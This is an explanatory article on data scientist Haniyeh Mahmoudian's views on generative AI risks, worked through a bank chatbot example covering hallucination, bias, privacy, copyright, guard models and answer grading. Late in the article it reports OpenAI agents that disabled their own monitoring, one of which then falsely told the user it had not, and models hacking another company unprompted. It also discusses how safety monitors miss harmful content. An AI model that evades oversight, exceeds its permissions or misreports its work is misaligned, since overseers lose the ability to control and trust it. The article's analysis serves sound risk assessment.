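# Haniyeh Mahmoudian on the risks of generative AI and large language models for organizations

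## Mahmoudian's work and the record of her views on generative AI

Haniyeh Mahmoudian is a data scientist and AI ethicist. She worked for DataRobot, an American company that sells software for building and running AI models, and in 2022 she joined the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC), a group of outside experts who advise the US President. Her early work dealt with predictive AI, models that output a score or a category, such as a borrower's risk of default. From 2023 she also wrote and spoke about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, and about what an organization should do before deploying it. In *Navigating the Unforeseen Risks of Generative AI Technology*, Gadiraju (2023) also distinguishes systems that create new content from older algorithms that classify or predict.

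Her advice on generative AI mostly concerns large language models (LLMs), which developers train on large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text. LLMs can perform many tasks, such as answering questions, summarizing, translating and drafting. They also pose risks that scoring models hardly pose. They can state falsehoods confidently, repeat personal data, generate biased or abusive text, or reproduce copyrighted material.

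### Career

Mahmoudian studied physics at Sharif University of Technology, then earned a doctorate in astronomy and astrophysics at the University of Bonn. According to The Org's *Haniyeh Mahmoudian*, a profile on a site that publishes company organization charts, she then worked as a data scientist at the payments software firm ACI Worldwide and at Oracle, where she focused on fairness in machine learning. At DataRobot she advised customers and researched privacy, bias and trust. DataRobot (2021) announced her appointment as Global AI Ethicist on 21 April 2021, to lead a new Applied AI Ethics Team that would give customers technical resources and governance frameworks. The Org dates her title from June 2019, but the company's own announcement is the more reliable source.

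VentureBeat (2021), which gave Mahmoudian an award for responsibility and ethics in AI, reported that she wrote DataRobot's code for statistical parity, a test of whether a model gives the favorable outcome to different groups at the same rate. For example, a lending model that approves 60 of every 100 applicants from one group and 45 of every 100 from another falls short of parity by 15 percentage points.

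She also wrote plain-language explanations of the results. She told VentureBeat that informing non-technical staff that their model is biased solves nothing unless the explanation also points them to the data behind the problem. She did not think one measure of fairness fits every case. An employer who wants a diverse workforce will look at representation, whereas a health care provider will care more about whether the model wrongly denies patients access. According to VentureBeat, her research on modeling risk levels contributed to the US government's COVID-19 forecasting and to Moderna's vaccine trials.

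In 2022 the U.S. Department of Commerce appointed Mahmoudian as one of the first 27 members of the National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC). Congress had provided for the committee in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, and it first met on 4 May 2022. Its members also included people from Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and civil society groups, as well as academics and a representative of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. By July 2023 Mahmoudian was co-chair of the committee's working group on AI Futures.

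Mahmoudian's current position is uncertain. The Org lists September 2024 as the date she left DataRobot, but no other source confirms this. The same profile still lists her as an adviser to NAIAC, although members serve three-year terms and hers would have ended in 2025 unless she was reappointed. No public statements by her from 2025 or 2026 have been found.

### From a credit score to a written answer

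A bank that already uses predictive AI to decide on loans might move into generative AI by adding an LLM-based assistant to its website. The assistant would answer customers' questions from the bank's internal documents: fee schedules, loan terms and the handbook for call center staff.

The credit model takes in a fixed set of facts, such as income, debts and payment history, and produces one number, the estimated chance that the applicant will default. The bank can compare that number with what happens. If the model gives 1,000 borrowers a default risk of 8 percent each, about 80 of them should default. Staff can also run Mahmoudian's parity test on the approvals. The bank can't check the predictions for applicants it rejected, because it never learns whether they would have repaid, but everyone agrees on what a correct prediction would have been.

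A customer writes to the assistant that she has lost her job and asks whether she can skip next month's payment. In a method called retrieval-augmented generation, software searches the internal documents for relevant passages. It combines them with her question and the bank's standing instructions into a prompt, the text that goes into the model. The LLM then generates a reply piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of the text so far.

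A dozen different replies might serve this customer well, and a bad one can fail in several ways at once. It might give the correct fee but omit the application deadline, rely on a policy the bank withdrew last year, or be accurate but too cold for someone who has just lost her income. Each fault needs its own test, and some need a person's judgment. Statistical parity cannot be applied directly either, because the replies contain no approvals to count. The bank could ask whether customers who write in broken English get equally helpful answers, but somebody would first have to decide what counts as helpful.

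Hallucination is the fault most peculiar to this technology. It is fluent output that is false or unsupported by the source it should rest on. The American Academy of Actuaries recounts the case of two American lawyers, Steven Schwartz and Peter LoDuca, who filed a legal brief with case citations that ChatGPT had made up. The brief passed review, and the errors came to light only when opposing counsel read it. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm and ordered them to notify the real judges named on the invented opinions. The bank's equivalent would be an assistant that promises a payment holiday that none of its documents provide for. A customer is even less likely than a law firm to spot the mistake, since she cannot see the documents. Mahmoudian's two DataRobot articles on generative AI do not use the word "hallucination"; the closest she comes is discussing how to score the correctness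 of an LLM's answers.

Mahmoudian distinguishes predictive AI from LLMs by their range of uses. In DataRobot's *Open Source AI Models* (2024), she and Michael Schmidt, the company's chief technology officer, gave the example of a hospital model that identifies patients at high risk of readmission. The hospital can use the model only for that purpose and must give it the kind of information it was trained on. A single LLM could summarize the same patients' charts, suggest treatment plans and help doctors communicate with them. Mahmoudian and Schmidt argued that regulating a predictive model is nearly the same as regulating its use, because each model has only one. Since an LLM has many uses, they wanted regulators to concentrate on those uses rather than on the model, because penalties on developers could hold back innovation and beneficial applications.

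That conclusion suits DataRobot, which sells tools for governing the uses of AI, and the article recommends those tools. A substantive objection is that a defect in the training data carries over into every product built on the model, and a bank that buys access to an LLM can neither inspect nor repair that data. Mahmoudian and Schmidt answered this objection only in part. They held that developers of every kind of generative model must follow guidelines for responsible development, and they noted that companies with closed models had generally not shared their risk findings.

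Still, she did not take up the emphasis on use for the sake of the product. In July 2023, commenting on OpenAI's plans for controlling far more capable systems, she told Crouse (2023), in *OpenAI Is Hiring Researchers to Wrangle ‘Superintelligent’ AI*, that no single approach would fit every case and that evaluation would have to vary with the context. Two years earlier she had advised VentureBeat's readers to pick the processes that suited their own industry and projects. The bank therefore cannot rely on a vendor's general test results for an LLM to learn how the assistant handles questions about missed payments.

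Later work from MIT divides the risks in a similar way. *Mapping the Generative AI Risk Space*, by Van der Meulen, Lefebvre and Wixom, traces risk to separate components, from the training data and underlying model to prompts, outputs and decisions about use. Stackpole's *Where to look for generative AI risks* distinguishes "embedded" risks, which are inherent in the technology, from "enacted" risks, which arise from how an organization deploys it. The made-up payment holiday begins as an embedded risk, but whether it harms anyone depends on what the bank does, such as whether it lets the assistant reply unsupervised and whether it honors the payment holiday.

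The bank will want guardrails, which are checks or rules that limit what an AI system may take in, put out or do. Engineers often mean only software, such as a filter that stops the assistant from revealing account numbers. Mahmoudian used the word more broadly. In an episode of the podcast How AI Happens, *DataRobot's Global AI Ethicist Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Ph.D* (2023), she said that people tend to think of good practice in data science, and that "we should also expand it to the governance and ethics side". By that definition, a rule that the compliance department must approve any new set of documents before anyone connects it to the assistant is also a guardrail. Unlike a filter, which acts on every message, an approval rule works only if people follow it. But the bank cannot use a filter to decide whether it should offer the assistant to customers in financial distress.

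### The sources and whose views they carry

Mahmoudian's public record on these subjects is small, and she spoke in more than one capacity. She gave some views as her own and presented others in articles that promote her employer's software. NAIAC, a committee of 27 people from rival companies, universities and unions, voted on the texts it adopted, so no single sentence in them is reliable evidence of what she herself thought.

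The document with the clearest standing is the *Testimony of Haniyeh Mahmoudian, Global AI Ethicist* (2023), which she submitted to a subcommittee of the House Armed Services Committee for a hearing on AI on the battlefield. She stated that she was testifying in her individual capacity and that nobody should attribute her views to any organization, but the committee's official record, *Man and Machine* (2024), lists her under DataRobot's name. She discussed trust in AI and its governance, using the military as her example. Her written statement never mentions LLMs or generative AI, and the closest passage is about software that reviews and translates intelligence reports. The other two witnesses were Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, who warned of a flood of misinformation from generative AI, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, who described his company's platform for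 evaluating LLMs.

Her podcast interviews cover AI ethics in general. On How AI Happens she talked about reducing bias, monitoring models and the elements of trust, which she said include ethics. On EqualAI's *In AI We Trust?* she discussed company culture and the questions to ask before designing a model. The host, Miriam Vogel, was also her colleague as chair of NAIAC. Regulating AI's *Educating Society on Responsible Use of AI* comes closer to generative AI. In that interview she discussed deepfakes and their effect on democracy, and the need for companies to tell people when they are using an AI system. In the press, besides her comments to Crouse, she told the trade publication EE Times that privacy protections need a foundation in federal law. Qwoted, a service that connects reporters with experts, reproduces the remark on her profile.

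The main source for her views on LLMs in particular is *Potential Risks of Generative AI According to NAIAC*, an article on the blog of her employer, DataRobot. It summarizes a NAIAC finding on the future risks of AI and then describes the DataRobot features meant to reduce them. It most likely appeared in November or December 2023, because its footnotes link to committee files that the government's site stored under November, and a DataRobot blog listing places it before the company's review of the year. The article with Schmidt, published on 4 January 2024, also starts with a NAIAC recommendation and then describes the product.

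| Date | Source | Capacity | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 March 2023 | How AI Happens | Podcast guest | AI in general |
| 26 April 2023, according to DataRobot's newsroom | EqualAI | Podcast guest | AI in general |
| 7 July 2023 | Crouse | Comment to the press | Long-term and present risks of AI |
| 18 July 2023 | Mahmoudian, testimony | Individual witness | AI in general, in military use |
| Late 2023 | DataRobot, article on risks | Writing for her employer | Generative AI and LLMs |
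| 4 January 2024 | DataRobot, article on open source models | Writing for her employer, with Schmidt | Generative AI and LLMs |
| Undated, after President Biden's AI order of October 2023 | Regulating AI | Podcast guest | Regulation, AI literacy, deepfakes |

In July 2023 Mahmoudian told Crouse that an exclusive focus on extinction and other distant dangers could overshadow present problems such as privacy, fairness and accountability, though she called the long-term questions essential too. In October NAIAC adopted a statement that arguments about existential risk should not detract from work on existing risks, and she later quoted it in her article for DataRobot. Because she sat on the committee and wrote the article, these sources do not independently support her view, but her comment to Crouse shows that she held it before the committee voted.

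Her views on the practical handling of LLMs cannot be cross-checked in this way. Nearly everything specific she published about testing and monitoring them is in the two company articles, which also describe features for sale. Her independent statements concern AI in general, so readers have to work out how they apply to a case like the bank's assistant. The latest source that can be dated is from January 2024. Van der Meulen and colleagues describe organizations that have since moved on to AI agents, which take actions as well as write answers, and say this has multiplied the organizations' risks.

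## Listing the risks before adopting a language model

In her written testimony to Congress, Mahmoudian said that well-intentioned AI had so often harmed the people it was supposed to help because developers had not examined their systems closely enough and had not understood what could go wrong. A bank that plans to put an LLM-based assistant on its website can address that lack of understanding with little effort by listing the risks before it chooses a product. The list should include hallucination, bias, exposure of private data and copyright. Mahmoudian covered these unevenly. Bias is her specialty, and she returned to privacy several times, though briefly. She mentioned copyright once in passing and touched on hallucination only indirectly.

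### Hallucination

In her DataRobot article on risks, Mahmoudian wrote that many LLM deployments lack any real-time check on the validity and reliability of their answers, and she presented correctness scores as the solution. NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), the committee findings she was summarizing, lists a blunter measure suggested by experts, which was to teach the public that LLMs "are not designed to give advice" and should not be relied on without scrutiny. This warning matters for the bank because its customers will want advice from the assistant.

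The fault comes from how an LLM produces text. Suppose a customer asks how many days before the due date she must apply for a payment holiday. If the search software has put the right page of the loan terms into the prompt, the most likely continuation is usually the number on that page. If the search missed the page, the most likely continuation is still a number, because answers to such questions nearly always contain one, and a wrong number such as "fourteen" reads as smoothly as the correct one. Retrieval makes such errors rarer but doesn't eliminate them, since the software may also fetch a withdrawn version of the terms, or the model may combine a rule for mortgages with a rule for car loans.

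Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explained why further training had not solved the problem. Most of the tests developers use to compare models give a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of guessing correctly therefore scores 0.2 points on average by guessing and zero by saying "I don't know", so developers who tune for the score end up with a model that guesses. If the tests deducted a point for each wrong answer, the same guess would average 0.2 minus 0.8, or minus 0.6, and the model would score higher by saying "I don't know".

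OpenAI compared two of its models on a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1 percent of them, got 24 percent right and got 75 percent wrong. The newer one, GPT-5-thinking-mini, declined to answer 52 percent, got 22 percent right and got 26 percent wrong. The older model scored slightly higher on accuracy, but a bank should still prefer the newer one because it gave about a third as many wrong answers.

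A company may have to pay for false statements its chatbot makes. In February 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot wrongly stated that customers could claim a bereavement discount after flying. The correct policy was elsewhere on the same website, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should trust one page over another. The decision does not bind American courts, but a bank whose chatbot misstates loan terms should not count on the defense that its published terms were accurate.

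### Bias

Mahmoudian thinks the meaning of fairness depends on how a system is used. She told TechRepublic in July 2023 that in facial recognition, it might mean equal accuracy for everyone. For the bank's assistant, it could reasonably mean that customers with the same problem get equally good help regardless of how they write.

An LLM can fall short of that without anyone intending it. It learns which words tend to occur together in human writing, and people judge each other by their speech. If writers have often described speakers of a dialect as careless or dishonest, the model can absorb the association. Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, interviewed Rita Orji and Chowdhury Abdullah, who won a best paper award for work on this problem at the AIES conference on AI, ethics and society in October 2026. They gave ten open-weight models, which anyone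 can download and inspect, the same sentences in Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. They assessed the words each model used to describe the speaker, such as "reliable" or "irresponsible". The sentences had the same meaning and did not mention race, so any difference in the descriptions had to come from the dialect.

Orji and Abdullah set the test in housing because researchers had already documented this kind of discrimination there. In telephone experiments from the late 1990s onward, American landlords offered callers who sounded Black fewer viewings, often before asking about their income. Orji and Abdullah had the models judge the speaker as a possible tenant, neighbor and roommate so they could check whether bias changes as the relationship becomes closer.

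Abdullah told Smith that ordinary testing misses this bias because it sits in the probabilities a model assigns to words, and may never show in the text. In an invented example, a model completing "this customer is" gives "reliable" a probability of 60 percent and "irresponsible" 20 percent for one dialect, but 50 and 30 percent for another. A tester who looks only at the most likely word sees "reliable" both times. If the bank also uses the model to decide, for example, which customers in difficulty get a phone call and which get a form letter, the ten-point shift could change the outcome for borderline cases.

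The design gives strong evidence that dialect causes the differences, because nothing else varies. It gives weaker evidence about how a commercial model would treat a question on missed payments, which is a different task from describing a stranger. Orji advised testing a model on its users' dialects before deployment. The study also complicates Mahmoudian's statement to Congress that methods for finding and reducing bias "already exist today" and developers simply fail to use them. That was a fair description of credit models, whose approvals anyone can count, but a bank that rents an LLM may have no access to the model's probabilities.

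### Exposure of private data

In the same testimony, Mahmoudian listed privacy-preserving techniques among the tools that developers had but neglected. In her article for DataRobot, she advised organizations to choose an LLM based on their privacy requirements and the vendor's policy on capturing data. They might choose a supplier that guarantees business customers' privacy or a model on privately controlled computers. She also described guard models that look for sensitive data. The federal privacy rules she wanted were still not close to adoption in May 2026, when K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) described Congress as still negotiating the basic questions.

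In PodRocket's *Privacy in the Age of Agents with Niloofar Mireshghallah*, an episode recorded when OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was new, the researcher argued that the greater threats are now leaks through what goes into and comes out of AI agents, inferences that models draw from small clues, and aggregation, in which someone uses a model to collect scattered facts about a person. One example was a pet's name buried in the code of a web page, since banks have long used pets' names as security questions. Mireshghallah argued that the best-known danger is no longer the problem. That danger is memorization, in which a model repeats personal details from its training data.

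This is one expert's judgment rather than a measurement, but it fits the bank's position well because the bank cannot change the training data and does control what it gives the assistant. A customer might explain that she lost her job during cancer treatment. Her message then goes to the model's vendor and may stay in its logs. Or the bank might load old call center notes into the document store so the assistant can learn from similar cases. The search software finds one, and the reply mentions a nurse in a small town whose hospital closed in March. A filter for account numbers would miss this, although the nurse's neighbors would immediately recognize the nurse. Mahmoudian's advice about choosing a vendor helps with the first leak but not the second, which the bank can prevent only by keeping such notes out of the store or removing identifying details.

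### Copyright

Mahmoudian's only known comment on copyright is the phrase "copyright breaches" in the article for DataRobot. It appears in a list of growing concerns, between personal privacy and reliance on AI tools, and NAIAC had earlier given the same list in the same order. She did not say whether training on protected works is lawful, who should pay when a model reproduces them, or what a company should do about it. None of the product features she described addresses copyright breaches.

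Copying can happen at several points. Developers copy books, articles and images to train a model. The model may then reproduce passages, especially ones that appeared many times in the training data. The bank also copies documents when it loads them into the assistant's store. Its fee schedules are safe to use because it owns them, but it could infringe copyright if the assistant quotes a debt advice handbook to thousands of customers when the bank licensed it for 20 staff to read.

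The most expensive legal development of 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, concerned the first kind of copying. In June, the federal judge William Alsup ruled that training an LLM on lawfully purchased books was fair use, the American exception that permits some copying without permission, but that building a permanent library from pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book. The plaintiffs had not alleged that the model passed copies of their books to users, so the case did not settle how the law treats copied text in an LLM's answers, which matters most to a business publishing them. The bank would have to rely on its contract with the vendor for protection against such claims.

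### Present risks and future ones

All four risks exist today, and Mahmoudian feared that focusing only on extinction would overshadow such problems. But she told Crouse that it was crucial to consider the long-term questions "while simultaneously addressing" the concrete problems of current AI.

The committee's position was similar. NAIAC grouped future risks into malicious or unintended uses, economic and societal harms, and catastrophes. It also separated near-term risks, such as bias, invasions of privacy and job losses, from long-term ones, such as concentrated power and superintelligent AI at odds with human values. Mahmoudian's article quoted NAIAC's two-sentence statement *On AI and Existential Risk* (2023). The second sentence added that arguments about existential risk should not crowd out discussion of AI's benefits either.

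It is hard to establish how far these were her own words. The findings draw on a public hearing held on 3 August 2023 by the AI Futures working group, which she co-chaired, so her group probably prepared them. But the committee named no drafters, and the statement on existential risk does not mention a working group. By contrast, NAIAC's *AI Safety* (2024) credits the committee's Safety, Trust, and Rights group and six named contributors. Mahmoudian is not one of the six and appears only in the list of members.

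The committee offered two arguments that support putting present risks first. One is that long-term risks are more uncertain, because society has not yet experienced them. The other is that many catastrophic risks are familiar ones "taken to their extreme", so work on today's misuse should also reduce future misuse. The second argument is convincing for risks like election interference. The first is less convincing, because the size of a loss and the time needed to prepare also matter. A company insures its building against fire, for example, even though worn carpets are a much more certain expense.

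Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal and a pioneer of modern AI, told the working group in *NAIAC written statement by Yoshua Bengio* that bias and discrimination were established risks (Bengio, 2023). He expected misuse to threaten democracy and national security directly within one to three years. Loss of control, with a risk to human existence, might follow "in as little as 5 years, with great uncertainty". He wanted quick national regulation, talks with China as the immediate priority, and heavy spending on research, including classified work on defenses against "rogue AIs" by a network of non-profit laboratories in several democracies.

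NAIAC adopted more of his remedies than it shared of his urgency. Its findings include the division between open and classified research and even mention loss of control, but they leave out his dates. The committee noted that experts disagreed about timing and likelihood. In place of his discussion of China, it called for working with nations beyond the traditional American allies.

By May 2024 NAIAC had taken a more balanced position. It still called the evidence for catastrophic risks "largely speculative" for the time being, but warned against focusing on any one kind of risk at the expense of the others, a caution that applies equally to people who think only about present harms. The committee also reported that 86 percent of evaluations of generative AI covered what systems could do, while few covered how people used them or how that use affected society.

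Mahmoudian's emphasis makes more sense as advice to a company than to a government. The bank can reduce its assistant's false promises this month, but it can do almost nothing about superintelligence. A government can work on both, and if superintelligence needs years of research and diplomacy, waiting for solid evidence could mean starting too late.

### Her forecast about general AI

Sixteen days before Bengio's statement, Mahmoudian had given Congress her own forecast. At the House Armed Services Committee hearing, Representative Ro Khanna asked how far away artificial general intelligence (AGI) was, meaning AI as generally capable as a person. Elon Musk had told him five or six years. Alexandr Wang replied that the idea was poorly defined and that predictions about it often distracted from current issues. Klon Kitchen called the five-year timeline "aspirational". Mahmoudian agreed but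 said AI was heading in that direction, since the latest models could do some tasks nobody had trained them for. She said AGI would come, but "obviously, not in 5 years". She also said that investment in guardrails and safety should proceed alongside research on the technology.

Her five-year forecast runs until July 2028, so nobody can judge it yet. But "obviously" was too strong even in 2023. That same summer, Bengio told her working group that people might lose control of AI within about the same period, though he was very unsure of the timing.

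Anyone who relied on the forecast to put off safety work would now have less than two years of the forecast period left. Mahmoudian did not treat the forecast as a reason to wait, and her call for parallel investment makes sense whether general AI arrives in 2027 or 2040.

### A future risk that has arrived

In her article for DataRobot, Mahmoudian warned that AI systems might get around the safeguards meant to restrict them, either by perceiving a safety mechanism differently from the people who designed it or by finding its weak points. She was closely paraphrasing NAIAC, which had supported the point with a news report about researchers getting past chatbots' safety controls. In 2023, most of the available evidence was about people defeating safeguards, and the idea that an AI system might do so on its own was largely an extrapolation.

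In October 2026 OpenAI reported two cases in which its AI agents had disabled monitoring. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent working on a repair on 3 October switched off automatic alerts to the company's security team. During an earlier search of old chat messages, it had been told not to send any messages, and it treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts too. OpenAI discovered the second case on 6 October. An agent assigned to move a program to a new setup removed the program's monitoring so that the result would match a reference version, then falsely told the user that it had not done so.

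In both cases, the agents considered whether to keep the safeguards and took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI suggested that this might be "benign" over-persistence, meaning too much determination to finish a task, but said publicly that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. ABC News also noted that OpenAI's models had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, on their own initiative earlier in the year.

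The first incident closely fits Mahmoudian's warning, because the agent applied an instruction in a way the designers didn't intend. The two cases show that a future risk can become a present one within three years, so a list drawn up before adoption needs updates to when each risk is expected, as well as new risks. Two cases cannot show how common the behavior is, and the first doesn't show that the agents wanted to escape oversight.

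For the bank, the change would come when the assistant starts taking actions as well as answering questions. Suppose it can grant payment holidays, and each one triggers a notice to the compliance department. A manager tells it to stop sending duplicate messages about the same customer. If the assistant mistakes the compliance notice for a duplicate and stops sending it, it could keep granting payment holidays for weeks with nobody checking them.

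## Testing the system and checking its outputs

Once the bank has listed its risks, it needs a way to check for each one. In her article for DataRobot, Mahmoudian sorted these checks into three groups, which are ethics, performance and operations. Ethics concerns whether a system fits the values of the people who build and use it, and how it affects them. She included explanation, privacy, and the prevention of discrimination and harm in this group. Performance is how well the model does its job. Operations covers the reliability, security, maintenance and governance of the surrounding system.

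A single fault can belong to all three. For example, a false promise of a payment holiday is a wrong answer, hurts a customer who is already in difficulty, and may come from a withdrawn document that nobody removed. The framework is therefore most useful for deciding which staff to involve. The checks make more sense in the order the bank would use them.

### Choosing a model and defining quality

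The bank first lists the data that the assistant will handle and the rules that apply to it. It can use this list to shortlist models and decide where each may run. Mahmoudian mentioned using a vendor with privacy guarantees, a privately hosted model, or a setup in which the organization controls what leaves its network. She added that one organization may need different LLMs for different tasks. The bank could use a vendor's model for questions about opening hours and a private one for questions about missed payments.

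According to SiliconANGLE's *DataRobot announces new applied generative AI offering for building trustworthy AI apps* (2023), staff at Baptist Health South Florida, a DataRobot customer, used GPT-4 to answer questions about patient records, such as which meals were safe given a patient's medications, while keeping the records out of the model's training data. A bank should ask for the same guarantee that its data won't be used for training. It should also ask how long the vendor stores each message, since a vendor can keep data without training on it.

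Next the bank has to define a good answer, which often takes repeated feedback from experts or users, according to Databricks' *Key challenges in building GenAI apps*. Mahmoudian suggested that organizations define their own measures or use established ones, and her example was the Flesch reading-ease score. The formula takes a text and returns a number, with higher numbers for easier reading:

206.835 − 1.015 × (words per sentence) − 84.6 × (syllables per word)

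"You can skip one payment" has five words and six syllables, so it scores about 100. "You can't skip one payment" gets the same score, though it means the opposite. The bank can use the formula to find replies that customers will struggle to read, and have someone rewrite the instructions that produced them. But it needs another way to check whether the replies are true.

DataRobot's product documentation lists one possible check, called faithfulness, which compares an answer with its source to find possible hallucinations. It would catch an invented deadline but not an outdated one copied accurately from last year's terms, so somebody still has to keep the documents current.

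### Screening with guard models

A guard model is a second model that screens the LLM's inputs or outputs. Mahmoudian described using several together to keep the assistant on topic, detect toxic or biased text, and find sensitive data. In DataRobot's moderation software, the guards check the customer's prompt and the LLM's answer. The software returns the guards' scores, a decision on whether to block the prompt or the answer, and a note of any changes it made to the text. The bank decides in advance whether a given score should lead to blocking the answer, masking an account number, or passing the case to an employee.

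In an invented example, the bank's assistant gives 100,000 answers a day, and 1 percent of them, or 1,000, contain sensitive data. A guard catches 95 percent of these and wrongly flags 2 percent of the 99,000 harmless answers. It stops 950 leaks and misses 50, but it also flags 1,980 harmless answers. Only about 32 percent of the 2,930 flagged answers contain sensitive data. If an employee needs two minutes to review each flagged answer, the bank needs about 12 people working full time.

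Most of the guard's alarms are false even though it is fairly accurate, because harmless answers outnumber sensitive ones by 99 to 1. Adding guards causes more false alarms. If three guards each wrongly flag 2 percent of harmless answers, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they wrongly flag almost 6 percent of them.

A guard usually produces a score, and the bank can adjust the balance by choosing the threshold above which a score counts as an alarm. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two rows are also invented.

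| Threshold | Sensitive answers caught | Sensitive answers missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 990 | 10 | 5,940 | 14% |
| Middle | 950 | 50 | 1,980 | 32% |
| High | 800 | 200 | 297 | 73% |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one prevents 150 leaks but adds 1,683 false alarms, or about 11 per leak prevented. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one prevents only 40 more leaks and adds 99 false alarms for each. Whether the extra false alarms are acceptable depends on what the software does when it raises an alarm. If it only masks a number, a false alarm does the customer little harm, and the bank can set the threshold low. But a false alarm that blocks the whole reply leaves a customer who has just lost her job without an answer.

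Real guards show the same trade-off, and it is sometimes steeper. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) tested an unmodified guard on 105 harmful requests that a language model had answered. The guard caught none of them when it was allowed to flag only 0.1 percent of ordinary chats, and 68 percent when it was allowed to flag 10 percent. *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models and found that some blocked large amounts of safe content while others let through much unsafe content.

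A vendor's headline figure can obscure how often a guard's alarms would be false in actual use. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a guard that caught 96.7 percent of harmful items and wrongly flagged 9.05 percent of harmless ones, and 99 percent of its alarms were correct. Those three figures are consistent only if about nine in ten test items were harmful. At the bank's rate of one harmful item in a hundred, only about 10 percent of the guard's alarms would be correct. The bank would probably do somewhat better, since the harmless test items contained language that people associate with harm, and most questions about loans don't.

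The choice of guard also matters. *Exstill* (2026) compares its developers' two guards with four public ones on 72,229 items in six languages. On a set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the larger of the developers' guards wrongly flagged 9.8 percent, while three of the public guards flagged between 17.8 and 29.2 percent. The developers have an interest in the result, so the ranking needs confirmation. All four of these studies concern harmful content rather than leaked account details, so the bank would have to measure its own rates.

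### Scoring answers for correctness

A guard that checks for sensitive data will not stop a false answer that contains none. To flag false answers, Mahmoudian recommended a correctness score. Users rate the LLM's answers, and a separate predictive model learns from the ratings which kinds of answers people approve of. The model then estimates how likely each new answer is to be right. The bank could have an employee review low-scoring answers and could track the average score over time.

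Jay Schuren, then DataRobot's chief customer officer, gave SiliconANGLE the example of bankers who question a chatbot about companies' annual filings. After each answer, users respond to the prompt "Is it useful: yes or no", and their votes are used to produce a probability. Schuren said that experts use the system first, and the wider team of analysts then benefits from their judgment. This design is sensible because experts can check the answers against the filings.

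The bank's customers cannot check whether the assistant's answers are correct. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 1,000 customers ask to skip a payment and the loan terms don't allow it. The assistant refuses 900 of them, and 40 percent of these click "useful". It tells the other 100 that they may skip the payment, and 85 percent of them click "useful", because the news is good and they won't learn it is false until they are charged a late fee. A model trained on these votes would give the wrong answer a score of about 85 percent and the correct one about 40. The score would measure how welcome or convincing an answer is, and the bank would send its correct answers for review because they scored lower.

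The error in the score can also affect the assistant. DataRobot's *Empowering AI builders with advanced LLM evaluation and assessment metrics* describes how the company's software collects answers that users have voted up and uses them for fine-tuning, which is further training on selected examples. If users voted up false answers, the LLM would learn to produce more of them.

The bank can address this by having people who know the loan terms label a random sample of answers. The sample has to be random because staff who check only low-scoring answers will never see the popular falsehoods. If they check 400 answers and find 12 wrong, the true error rate is probably between 2 and 5 percent. They can also compare their labels with the scores. If only 70 percent of the answers that scored around 90 are right, the scores are too high, and the bank can retrain the model on the experts' labels.

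Experts cannot read 100,000 answers a day, so many companies have a second LLM grade them. Stack Overflow's *Who watches the watchers* (2025) notes that these graders tend to give wordier answers higher scores and to judge mathematics poorly. Engineers therefore give them hand-labeled reference answers, which some call "golden datasets".

In *No Free Labels* (2025), Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues measured how much reference answers help LLMs grade. Financial professionals wrote 160 difficult questions with reference answers, and the researchers added 40 questions on mathematics and reasoning from an existing test. Six LLMs answered all 200 questions, and human annotators judged each of the 1,200 answers three times, marking an answer wrong if any part of it was wrong. Five of the LLMs then graded the answers. The researchers reported the LLMs' agreement with the humans as Cohen's kappa,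 which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The graders did badly on questions they could not answer themselves. When GPT-4o graded single answers to questions it had got wrong, its kappa was 0.16, little better than chance. Given an expert's reference answer, it reached 0.81. A small model with a reference could outperform GPT-4o without one. But incorrect references made grading worse. In one comparison across all five graders, agreement fell from 0.46 with no reference to 0.21 with an incorrect one.

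Newer models can answer more of the questions than the models in this study could. But no model can work out what this bank charges for a late payment from general ability alone, so a grader there will still need references. The experts took about an hour to prepare each question and its reference. At that rate, one employee could cover the bank's 200 most common questions in five weeks, and would have to revise the answers whenever the terms changed.

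DataRobot later ran into the problem itself. Its *Judging judges* describes a system that failed to find the data for a financial calculation and said the data was missing. The grader gave this response full marks, although the data was there. This flaw inflated results by 10 to 20 percent. The researchers then labeled 807 examples by hand and tested different graders against them. The best grader agreed with the human labels about 96 percent of the time, and GPT-4o mini, the team's usual choice, about 93 percent. These are good results, since a grader that passed everything would have agreed 62.4 percent of the time. They apply to graders that had a reference answer for comparison.

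### Monitoring cost, response time and text drift

After launch, the bank keeps measuring the system, and cost and response time are the simplest things to measure. The software records the price and duration of each exchange and reports totals, averages and alerts. If costs jump, the bank can shorten its prompts or move easy questions to a cheaper model. It should check the slowest response times as well as the average, because the average can be three seconds even when one customer in a hundred waits two minutes. Each guard the bank adds may also lengthen the wait.

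Text drift is a change over time in what users ask. The software measures it by comparing recent queries with those from an earlier period. Mahmoudian did not give a formula, but a simple method is to sort queries by topic and compare each topic's share. For example, at launch 60 percent of questions might concern fees, 30 percent loan terms and 10 percent missed payments. After a local factory closes, the shares might be 50, 25 and 25 percent. The share for missed payments has risen by 15 percentage points and the other two have fallen by the same total, so the drift is 15 percent.

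Mahmoudian wanted organizations to step in and begin new development when queries drift from the intended use. In this case, someone should read a sample of the new questions and have the lending experts test the answers. The bank might then add documents on hardship, or route hardship questions to staff until it does.

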